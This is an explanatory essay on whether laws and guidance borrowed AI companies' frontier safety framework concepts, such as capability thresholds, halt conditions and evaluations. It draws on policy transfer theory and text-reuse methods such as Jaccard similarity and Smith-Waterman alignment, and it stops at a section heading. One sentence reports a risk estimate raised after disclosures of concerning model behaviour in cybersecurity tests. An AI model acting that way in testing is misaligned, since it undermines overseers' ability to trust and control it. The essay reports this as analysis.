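# Policy transfer theory and the spread of frontier AI safety framework concepts

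## Frontier safety frameworks and the concepts they introduced

Laws and company policies on advanced AI now share a set of concepts, and it is often unclear whether lawmakers copied the companies, adapted what they found or came to the same ideas independently. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a document defining thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Some of those developers had been publishing such documents for two years when the law passed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, prints the Californian text next to the companies' own in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the two are clearly similar. Legislators may have borrowed from the companies, or both may have chosen the same tools because they faced the same problem.

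Frontier safety frameworks are published policies in which AI companies set out how they test their most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards they apply depending on the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The basic rule is that if a model is found to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer should have specified protections in place before going further.

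### One capability from test to release

Help with biological weapons is a good capability to follow, since eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey cover it in some form.

A developer starts with *severe-risk categories*, the kinds of very large harm it will test for. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Samadi (2026) notes in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a comparison of the main frameworks. Within each category, the developer describes a *threat model*, a plausible route from the AI model to the catastrophe. This description covers who is acting, what they lack, and how the model would supply it.

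A *capability threshold*, which is derived from the threat model, is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Footnotes specify that the attackers have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that the experts they would otherwise have to recruit number perhaps in the hundreds, and that the weapon could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

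The developer runs *dangerous-capability evaluations* to test how far a model could help with the harm in question. Some are question sets with known answers. Others are uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had participants work through one scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 people in the first and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results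 and agrees with the decision, but complains that Anthropic never specified what score would have changed it. The complaint seems fair, since Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which test results would settle the matter. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore takes a good deal of judgement.

*Tied safeguards* are protections that a framework attaches to a threshold in advance. For the lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to keep or improve a package it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The package includes classifiers (smaller programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and exemptions for trusted users. It also includes security controls against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and continual attempts to break the defences.

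The developer then has to decide on release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model had reached the lower threshold but not, with some uncertainty, the higher one. Anthropic released it to everyone as Fable, with biology safeguards switched on, and gave only vetted users a less restricted version, Mythos. A developer can also change the safeguards without changing the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still blocking virology and toxicology.

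A *halt condition* is a commitment to stop deploying or developing a model until the necessary safeguards are ready. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Three more concepts matter because governments use them. A *published framework* requirement makes the document itself a duty, so a developer must write one and make it public. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a rule applies. It measures size, and a regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model. An *incident report* is an account of a serious failure or misuse that a developer gives to an authority or the public. Such reports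 can affect risk ratings. In the same system card, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. METR's list of common elements includes neither compute thresholds nor incident reports, so when one of them appears in a law, the frameworks are not the obvious source.

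### Where the idea came from

These frameworks are only partly the developers' own work. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first policy followed as a pilot that September. Anthropic dates version 1.0 of its policy to 19 September 2023. According to Samadi's summary, METR's proposal already linked more powerful models to more demanding protections, used evaluations to decide whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and attached a defined response to each level. METR has since stayed involved by offering advice to developers who are considering a framework and supplying example drafts in *Published company policies*, its index of the documents. A lawmaker who borrowed the idea of a capability threshold could therefore have got it from a company, from METR, or from someone who had read both.

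Anthropic wanted others to imitate it. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes good risk governance as "exportable", and an entry from October 2024 offers the policy as an example that others might draw on for their own. Anthropic's chief executive gives a more commercial account of how practices spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over, and says those companies then "become much more interested". These sources are good evidence that Anthropic intended its practices to spread, but the evidence that they did is one interested party's recollection, and it concerns companies, not governments.

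The developers' biological thresholds are recognisably the same but share hardly any wording, which shows how loosely the idea spread within the industry. OpenAI refers to "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft describes a medium-skilled actor, such as one with a science education. G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, describes an individual with only introductory biology experience. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and adds a test of expected harm.

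### What METR counted

METR first surveyed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024. By March 2025 its survey covered twelve frameworks, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR checked each one for nine elements and repeated the survey in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
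| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | 12 |

Between the two dates, xAI gained a condition for halting deployment, NVIDIA gained one for halting development, and both gained accountability measures. The number of companies counted for evaluation timing stayed at nine because Meta joined the list and xAI dropped off it.

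METR counts whether an element is present, not how strong it is, so a firm promise and a vague intention score the same. The nine elements are the ones METR had found in the first three frameworks, and it said in March 2025 that it was checking whether the newer documents contained them too. This method makes continuity with the early frameworks easier to find than anything new. The count of twelve is also incomplete. METR mentions similar documents from IBM and Samsung without counting them, and twenty companies had by then signed the pledge, begun at the Seoul summit in May 2024, to publish a framework.

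The frameworks also differ in what they cover under the same headings. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common risk categories, but Meta and G42 leave out automated AI research. Cohere's list is very different and includes malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

### What developers have changed since

METR last updated the survey on 9 December 2025. Some of the commitments it counted have changed since then, and others had already changed by then without affecting the totals.

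OpenAI's first framework allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and further development only of models that scored "high" or lower. Version 2 replaced these fixed limits with a judgement on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. The new wording was seriously tested in 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September) that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company said it was preparing stronger safeguards for release. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework again, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

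Anthropic's early revisions to its framework were small, but several loosened its requirements. After finishing one round of evaluations three days past its three-month deadline, the company extended the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 24 February 2026, was a rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call it the policy's most significant update yet. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.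 It expects to meet some of the recommendations in any case, including those for the lower biological threshold, but says it cannot commit to following them all unilaterally. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Version 3.4 still has a halt condition, but a much narrower one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a model past its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

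*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, defends it partly by arguing that Anthropic could always have dropped the old promise through a revision. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In exchange, the company added some duties, chiefly to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases.

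Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, the company stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, places that model below the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's overall trajectory.

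At the end of the month, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It did so even though it had given up its unconditional promise to pause, and Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

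METR's December 2025 count uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. Anyone repeating the count now would have to decide whether a promise that depends on competitors still qualifies as a condition for halting. Lawmakers who drafted rules in 2025 could have borrowed from the older Anthropic text, which made a firmer commitment, but not from the newer one. Any comparison should therefore use the version in force at the time.

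The main public texts with similar concepts are these:

- October 2023: Britain's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*
- May 2024: the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from the AI Seoul Summit
- September 2024: China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, with a second version in September 2025
- December 2024: safety commitments by Chinese AI companies
- January 2025: South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026
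- February 2025: China's revised national emergency response plan
- July 2025: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI
- September 2025: California's Senate Bill 53
- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act, with an Illinois law after it

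## How political scientists classify and explain borrowed policy

Policy transfer is the use of knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one setting to make policy in another. Political scientists have studied it under that name since the 1990s. Research on *policy diffusion* began earlier, in the 1960s, with studies of American states and cities. Diffusion is the spread of a policy across many jurisdictions whose choices influence one another. Diffusion researchers usually count adoptions across many governments, while transfer researchers more often look closely at a few. Stone (2012), in *Transfer and translation of policy*, criticises diffusion studies for paying little attention to how a policy changes as governments adopt it. The transfer literature is the better place to start here because the main question about laws that resemble AI companies' safety frameworks is how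 the policy changed as governments adopted it.

### Degrees of transfer

Richard Rose, a political scientist at the University of Strathclyde, asked in 1991 whether a programme that works in one country would work in another. He called answering this question *lesson-drawing*. Officials with a problem look at what another government does about a similar one, and judge in advance whether its programme would work for them. Rose listed five ways they might use what they found. They could copy the programme, adjust it for local conditions (emulation), combine elements from two places (a hybrid), combine elements from three or more (a synthesis), or treat it only as a stimulus for something new.

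David Dolowitz and David Marsh thought this made borrowing sound more rational and voluntary than it often is, since governments sometimes adopt a policy under pressure from another government or an international body. In 1996 they introduced the term "policy transfer" to cover both voluntary and coerced borrowing. Benson and Jordan note in their 2011 review of the field, *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?*, that Dolowitz and Marsh kept Rose's degrees but merged hybridization and synthesis. In *Learning from abroad* (2000), Dolowitz and Marsh called the merged category "combinations". Rose later added to his list of degrees.

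| Version | Degrees |
| --- | --- |
| Rose, 1991 | Copying, emulation, hybridization, synthesis, inspiration |
| Dolowitz and Marsh, 1996 | Copying, emulation, hybridization and synthesis together, inspiration |
| Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000 | Copying, emulation, combinations, inspiration |
| Rose, 2005 | Photocopying, copying, adaptation, hybrid, synthesis, disciplined inspiration, selective imitation |

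The longest list is hard to apply to documents. Telling a hybrid from a synthesis, for instance, requires knowing exactly how many sources the drafters used. The evidence will probably not support more than four degrees of transfer in most cases.

*Copying* means taking over a text or arrangement with little or no change. In 1926, for example, Turkey's parliament adopted a translation of the Swiss Civil Code with few alterations. Stone considers straightforward copying of legislation unusual.

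In *emulation*, the borrower keeps the idea and structure of a model but writes its own details. In 1809, Sweden created an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against the administration on parliament's behalf. Britain set up its own version in 1967 but required citizens to send their complaints through a member of parliament.

*Hybridization* combines elements of two or more models, or of a foreign model and a domestic one. The Australian constitution of 1901 combined a British-style cabinet answerable to the lower house with an American-style Senate in which every state has the same number of seats.

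*Inspiration* is the loosest degree of transfer, in which a foreign example prompts a policy but does not supply its content. For *State-federal diffusion and policy learning*, Mossberger interviewed people who had helped design the US federal government's Empowerment Zones, a programme for deprived areas. Many states already had something similar. The federal policymakers knew the general trends and drew a few broad conclusions, but none had actively searched for information about the state programmes, and they did not borrow from any particular state. This is close to inspiration, though even a few broad conclusions arguably count as some content.

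The degrees of transfer describe parts of a policy better than the whole, since one law could copy a definition, emulate a reporting duty and invent its own penalties. Inspiration is hard to detect by comparing documents. A foreign example prompts the policy, but the content comes from somewhere else, so the text may look just like one drafted without any knowledge of that example. Only the drafters' papers or recollections could show whether the example inspired them.

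### Who borrows, what they take and what gets in the way

Dolowitz and Marsh asked several questions about any transfer, including what degree of transfer occurred and who was involved. In 1996 they named six kinds of actor: elected officials, political parties, civil servants, pressure groups, policy entrepreneurs and experts, and supranational institutions. Later researchers added consultants, think tanks, charitable foundations, local governments and transnational corporations.

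Dolowitz and Marsh distinguished voluntary from coercive transfer. Officials may borrow a policy voluntarily because they are dissatisfied with an existing one, are unsure what to do, or need a respectable precedent for something they already want. Coercion can be direct, as when a lender makes a loan conditional on economic reforms, or indirect, as when countries depend on each other so heavily that one country's policy puts pressure on the rest. The boundary between voluntary and coercive transfer is often unclear. Benson and Jordan point out that EU member states must first approve the rules that later bind them, and other scholars have proposed intermediate categories such as "semi-coercive" transfer.

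Governments can borrow goals, policy instruments, administrative techniques, institutions, ideologies, concepts and negative lessons (what to avoid). Stone distinguishes "hard" transfer of instruments, legislation and practices from "soft" transfer of ideas and norms. In Stone's view, think tanks and campaign groups are better at soft transfer, while officials do more of the hard kind. Soft transfer is also much more common, because people pick up ideas from each other all the time but rarely turn them into institutions. For example, the belief that developers should test a model before release could easily spread this way, but governments much more rarely copy a legal duty to test that carries a penalty.

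Officials can borrow policies from within their own country as well as from abroad. Dolowitz and Marsh expected them to look first at their country's past successes and failures, and only then at foreign governments. Researchers have since found borrowing between levels of government, through international organisations and within professional networks. Domestic sources are the easiest to overlook when a policy seems to match a foreign text.

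Constraints on transfer include earlier policy commitments, incompatible institutions or ideologies, and a lack of money or expertise. Rose also expected complex programmes to spread less readily than simple ones. As Wolman (2009) summarises the distinction in *Policy Transfer*, a simple programme has a single goal, a direct theory of cause and effect, clear objectives and predictable results. Wolman also reports a test by Nicholson-Crotty on 57 policies that spread among American states between 1850 and 2001. The less complex policies spread faster.

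If this holds for AI, compute thresholds, which are single numbers, should spread between countries more easily than capability thresholds, which take testing and judgement to apply.

Borrowed policies can also fail after adoption, and Dolowitz and Marsh gave three reasons. In *uninformed* transfer, the borrowers know too little about how the policy works where it came from. In *incomplete* transfer, they leave out something that made it work. In *inappropriate* transfer, they pay too little attention to differences between the two settings. Stone's account of think tanks fits this last type. Think tanks grew up in Anglo-American democracies, and donors supported them in developing countries, some with weak bureaucracies or semi-authoritarian governments, where they operated quite differently.

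The other two kinds of failure could also occur with AI frameworks. A legislature could make developers commit to fixed capability thresholds without realising how loosely Anthropic, for example, ties its thresholds to test results. Or it could require the thresholds but omit the safeguards attached to them. Neither problem depends on how closely the law follows the original wording, and an exact copy can fail for all three reasons.

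### Why policies spread

The degree of transfer describes how much of a policy survived, and a separate set of terms, the *mechanisms* of diffusion, covers why anyone adopted it. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four:

- *Learning*: officials adopt a policy because it seems to have worked elsewhere.
- *Economic competition*: they adopt or reject it because of how their economy would fare against their neighbours'.
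- *Imitation for legitimacy*: they want to resemble a government they admire, whatever the policy's results.
- *Coercion*: a more powerful government or institution forces or presses them.

Diffusion scholars often call imitation for legitimacy "emulation", which can be confused with the degree of transfer of the same name. Gilardi (2016) uses the word this way when describing a consensus on three broad classes of mechanism: learning, emulation and competition.

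Shipan and Volden tried to separate learning, imitation, competition and coercion by studying three types of antismoking law in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. They had no direct measure of whether a city's law had succeeded, so they measured the opportunity to learn, meaning how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the law. For imitation, they looked at whether a city followed its nearest larger neighbour. Competition concerned economic effects between nearby cities, such as the possible loss of restaurant customers. Shipan and Volden expected coercion by state governments to reduce adoption, because a state law can make a city law redundant or forbid it.

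Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. Imitation had a shorter-lived effect than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate. But the measures are indirect. A small city that follows a larger neighbour may do so out of admiration, or because it saw the policy work. They accept that the mechanisms are more distinct in theory than in practice, since a city can learn from a neighbour's smoking ban and worry about its economic effects at the same time. They also consider their measure of learning suitable only for policies that eventually prove successful, as these did.

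The mechanism and degree of a transfer do not always correspond. A council might copy an ordinance word for word because it had studied the results, or because it wanted to look like the city next door. Benson and Jordan report that coercive transfer within the EU appears to produce copying or emulation, but they also cite research in which the semi-coercive transfer of EU environmental goals led to only limited similarity between national policies. One therefore cannot infer a government's motives from how closely its text matches another, or infer how much it took from a known motive, such as a wish to keep AI companies from moving away. The same caution applies to the "Brussels effect", in which the size of the EU's market spreads its rules abroad.

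### Labels, translation and localization

Mossberger uses the term *policy label* for a general concept that is loosely connected to a policy's design and carries favourable associations. Mossberger's *The Politics of Ideas and the Spread of Enterprise Zones* follows one example through five American states. Enterprise zones are deprived areas where governments offer firms tax relief and other incentives to invest. The Reagan administration proposed them for inner cities, and both liberals and conservatives eventually took up the idea. According to Wolman's summary, the label spread more than the content, and states attached it to a very wide range of local development programmes.

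*Label transfer* is the adoption of a term without the procedure it named in the source. This, or something close to it, has already happened elsewhere in AI policy. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) studied the public lists in which governments disclose their own uses of AI. They observe that similar names, such as "AI register" and "use-case inventory", can refer to instruments with different legal statuses and public functions. The same could happen with "frontier AI framework". To check, one would compare what the term required of developers in the source with what the borrowing document requires.

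A policy's content can change as it spreads without anyone being careless. Stone uses the word *translation* for the way people repeatedly reinterpret a policy as they pass it on and take it up. International organisations, consultants and local officials all alter it along the way, and it keeps changing after adoption as it becomes part of existing institutions. One of Stone's examples is tobacco control. The idea was widely accepted, but the governments within the United Kingdom differed in how they adopted bans on smoking in public places. On this view, there may be no clear distinction between an original and its copy, especially when several parties revise their versions in response to each other.

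In *How Ideas Spread*, Acharya puts more weight on the receiving side. Acharya uses the term *localization* for the process in which local actors rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. They may *graft* it, by linking it to an existing local norm with similar requirements, and *prune* it, by rejecting the parts that don't fit. The concept comes from the history of Southeast Asia, where rulers adopted Hindu ideas of universal kingship to increase their authority without giving up older beliefs about a ruler's spiritual energy.

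Acharya expects localization when four conditions hold. Some existing norms must still be strong, even if others look inadequate. The foreign idea must have credible local advocates whom nobody can dismiss as agents of outsiders. It must be possible to graft the idea onto local norms without replacing them. Borrowing it should also offer those norms some wider recognition.

To test the argument, Acharya compared two proposals that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One came from European ideas about "common security", which regional thinkers had recast as "cooperative security". ASEAN responded by formalising security talks among its members and taking a central role in a new security institution for the wider Asia-Pacific. The other proposal would have loosened ASEAN's rule against interference in members' internal affairs. It failed and left only some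 weak policy instruments. The contrast is persuasive, but it covers only two proposals in one organisation, and the conditions are so loose that it would be hard to use them to predict which foreign ideas will fail.

Localization and hybridization can produce the same document. Hybridization describes the result, whereas Acharya's account of localization explains who made it and why: local participants usually want to strengthen institutions they already have. The older domestic practice therefore matters as much to a researcher as the foreign model. A researcher who reads only the foreign text will tend to see emulation, while one who reads only the domestic precedents may conclude that nobody borrowed anything.

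### Is transfer different from ordinary policymaking?

Oliver James and Martin Lodge argued in 2003 that the concepts of lesson-drawing and policy transfer add little. They considered lesson-drawing very similar to the conventional account of rational policymaking, in which officials search for options and choose the one most likely to work. Policy transfer, in their view, is defined so broadly that it is hard to distinguish from other kinds of policymaking, since almost every official uses some knowledge from another place or time. They also criticised the distinction between voluntary and coercive transfer, and doubted that researchers had shown how transfer affects a policy's success.

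Replies to criticisms of policy transfer theory are only partly successful. Benson and Jordan acknowledge that some criticisms of the voluntary and coercive categories remain unanswered, but say the distinction has lasted because researchers still use it, which is a weak defence. They give more weight to the complaint that the concept is too broad, and agree that by 2011 scholars had added so many types of transfer that almost any passing on of knowledge could count. They propose consolidating the existing concepts and connecting them to other theories. Stone also accepts that transfer cannot serve as a general theory of policy change, and considers it useful in combination with other approaches. Wolman's somewhat tighter definition requires that the adopting government knew at least something about the policy elsewhere and adopted its own as a result.

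James and Lodge's objection is strongest against the claim that transfer *explains* a law, because a legislature has its own reasons for acting and a foreign example rarely accounts for the decision. The objection is weaker against a claim about where a particular definition or number came from. Whether the drafters took it from an earlier document is a factual question, even if borrowing is an ordinary part of making policy.

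### What evidence would show transfer

The main rival explanation is *independent convergence*, in which a shared problem or established domestic practice produces similar texts without borrowing. According to Wolman, a government that responds to the same conditions as others without knowing about their policies has not taken part in a transfer. In practice, researchers must infer what the drafters knew and used. The table shows why no single kind of evidence is enough.

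| Evidence | What it would show | Why it is not enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | The relevant version of the source came first | Other early texts may contain the same idea |
| A route | A person, meeting or consultation connected the source to the drafters | The contact may have concerned something else |
| Access | The drafters had the source or knew its contents | They may have read it and ignored it |
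| Acknowledgement | The drafters named the source | They may cite it for respectability, or leave out an embarrassing one |
| Distinctive shared detail | The texts share wording, figures or mistakes that are unlikely to arise twice | Both may have taken them from a third text |
| Exclusion of common causes | A shared problem, a third text or domestic practice does not account for the match | Nobody can rule out every alternative |

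Access is weak evidence of borrowing where companies publish their frameworks online, because anybody could have read them. It would be stronger evidence for an unpublished draft. Acknowledgement is usually the most direct evidence, but officials can cite a policy that did not influence them or omit one that did. Interviews can fill the gaps, as Mossberger's did, especially by showing that officials knew about a policy but did not rely on it.

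Shared detail is worth more the less likely it would be without borrowing. One can write this as a rule for updating the odds:

odds of transfer after seeing the detail = odds before × (probability of the detail if the drafters borrowed ÷ probability of the detail if they did not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of borrowed AI laws and 60% of independent ones would mention biological weapons. Finding such a mention multiplies the odds of transfer by only about 1.3. Now suppose that 20% of borrowed laws but only 1% of independent ones would describe attackers with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, as the footnotes to Anthropic's higher biological threshold do. Finding that description multiplies the odds by 20. Multiplying again for each further match would overstate the evidence, because drafters who copy one sentence are likely to copy the next. A common ancestor could also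 explain several matches at once. For example, a law may resemble a company's framework because both drew on METR's original proposal. The absence of shared wording is weak evidence against transfer, since even the developers' related biological thresholds share hardly any.

Statistical patterns can also have more than one explanation. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) examined 602 state policies and found that proximity was the best predictor of diffusion from 1950 to 2000. Neighbouring states may have learned from each other or competed. They may also have independently wanted similar laws because they had similar economies and voters.

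Das and Guha dealt with this ambiguity more directly in their study of government AI registers. They recorded which of 23 kinds of information each register had a field for, then scored the similarity of each pair by dividing the number of fields that both included by the number that at least one included. They tested whether registers adopted within two years of each other were more alike than those adopted further apart, and found no significant pattern. The registers did share a core of descriptive fields, but Das and Guha warn that such similarity can arise from common administrative problems, widely circulating norms or the limited vocabulary for describing AI systems. To identify a mechanism of diffusion, they would want evidence of relationships between adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or a record of the policymakers' design decisions.

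A government's AI safety rules can resemble existing safety frameworks without being borrowed from them. A government worried about dangerous models could arrive at testing, security and incident reports by itself, since regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants already use versions of all three. It would be much less likely to arrive independently at the same unusual combination of a threshold, a test and a specified response.

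### When the first author is a company

Dolowitz and Marsh defined transfer as movement from one *political* setting to another, and Wolman deals with units of government. Read strictly, neither account covers a legislature that borrows from Anthropic or METR, but other researchers have widened the concept. Stone criticises the older studies for concentrating on exchanges between states and gives several examples of private rules that spread internationally. One is ISO 9000, a quality-management standard from a non-governmental organisation. By about 2010, more than 700,000 facilities in 164 countries had obtained ISO 9000 certificates.

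The theory therefore broadly fits the AI case, but most of this research does not cover some of the case's features. In the research, non-state bodies usually bring a policy to a government's attention or promote it across borders. AI companies wrote their own versions of the policy, and the resulting laws also regulate them. A government that borrows from a company has to consider whether the company favours rules that it already meets and its rivals do not. Model bills that companies help to draft for legislators raise the same concern. None of the four mechanisms quite describes a company lobbying for its own framework, since the company is neither coercing the legislature nor simply providing a lesson.

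Degrees of transfer are also harder to classify when a legislature adopts a company's rule. If a legislature turned a sentence from a company's framework into law, a comparison of the texts would show copying. But the company could revise its own promise whenever it liked, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, whereas it cannot revise a statute. Any comparison should therefore record legal force separately from wording.

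Learning is also more limited for frontier safety frameworks. City councils could eventually see that smoking bans reduced smoking and did not ruin restaurants. Lawmakers cannot yet observe whether the frameworks prevent catastrophes, because such catastrophes are rare and may never happen. They can learn that companies are able to write the frameworks and run the tests, which is evidence that the policy is feasible but not that it works.

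Governments also influence companies. Some later frameworks, for example, are partly responses to the Seoul pledge, and companies may rewrite their documents to match a law that legislators based on earlier versions. If a concept appears in both a framework and a law from 2025, either side could have borrowed it from the other.

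## Detecting borrowed wording in laws and guidance

Distinctive wording shared by two documents is some of the best evidence that one borrowed from the other. Computers can search for *text reuse*, which is identical or nearly identical wording in two documents, across far more documents than anyone could read. The methods come mainly from plagiarism detection and genetics. Political scientists have used them on American bills for more than a decade, and researchers have since tried them on AI bills and on state guidance about AI in schools.

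### Preparing and comparing the texts

Researchers first remove line numbers, page headers and tables of contents, and often punctuation and capitalization, so that differences in layout do not count as differences in wording. They then split each document into sections, sentences or short runs of words. These units usually work better than whole documents, because one borrowed paragraph barely affects the overall similarity of two long laws.

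A run of *n* consecutive words is an *n-gram*, and a text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 of them. Outside stock legal phrases, people rarely choose the same ten words in the same order by chance, so long shared n-grams suggest a common source. To turn the overlap into a score between 0 and 1, researchers often use *Jaccard similarity*, the measure Das and Guha applied to the fields in government AI registers. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two texts, then:

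J(A, B) = number of n-grams in both A and B ÷ number of n-grams in at least one of them

*Edit distance*, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A computer finds it by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. Then D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and every other entry is the smallest of these:

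- D(i − 1, j) + 1, for deleting a word
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, for inserting a word
- D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they do not

Dividing the distance by the length of the longer text, and subtracting the result from 1, gives a similarity score.

Both measures take in the whole of each text, so a long addition lowers the score even if the borrowed passage is intact. *Local alignment* avoids this problem by looking for the best-matching stretch and ignoring the rest. The usual method is the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published in 1981 for comparing genetic sequences. It gives points for matching words and takes points away for mismatches and for gaps, which are words in one text with no counterpart in the other. Each entry M(i, j) in its table is the score of the best alignment ending at word i of one text and word j of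 the other. That entry is the largest of these:

- M(i − 1, j − 1), plus the points for a match or minus the penalty for a mismatch
- M(i − 1, j), minus the gap penalty
- M(i, j − 1), minus the gap penalty
- 0

The alignment is local because the score cannot fall below zero. Once mismatch penalties cancel the points from earlier matches, the score returns to zero and a new alignment can start anywhere. The largest entry in the table is the final score, and following the path back from it recovers the matching passage.

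### An invented example

Suppose that two legislatures had passed these clauses, both invented:

- Clause A: "A developer shall publish a safety framework before deployment."
- Clause B: "Each large developer shall publish a written safety framework before deployment."

Clause A has nine words, so it contains seven three-word phrases. Clause B has eleven words, so it contains nine. The clauses share four of these phrases: "developer shall publish", "shall publish a", "safety framework before" and "framework before deployment". Together they contain 7 + 9 − 4 = 12 different phrases, so their Jaccard similarity is 4 ÷ 12, or 0.33.

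The edit distance is 3: one substitution ("each" for "a") and two insertions ("large" and "written"). The similarity score is 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73.

Local alignment can add 3 points for a match, subtract 2 for a mismatch and subtract 3 for a gap. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) used these weights in *Text as Policy* to compare bills from American state legislatures. The best alignment begins at "developer". Four matching words ("developer shall publish a") bring the score to 12, the gap at "written" reduces it to 9, and four more matches ("safety framework before deployment") raise it to 21. The alignment leaves out the opening words because they would lower the score.

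Two more invented clauses make the weaknesses of all three measures easier to see:

- Clause C: "A developer may publish a safety framework before deployment."
- Clause D: "No company may release an advanced model until it has made its risk policy public."

| Compared with clause A | Jaccard similarity, three-word phrases | Edit distance, in words | Local alignment score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
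| Clause B | 0.33 | 3 | 21 |
| Clause C | 0.40 | 1 | 22 |
| Clause D | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Clause C is the closest to A on every measure, but it replaces "shall" with "may", which turns a duty into an option. Clause D shares no words with A but imposes much the same duty. A high score is therefore a reason to read two passages side by side, but a low score is only weak evidence that the drafters did not borrow an idea.

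### Tracing the sources of Obamacare

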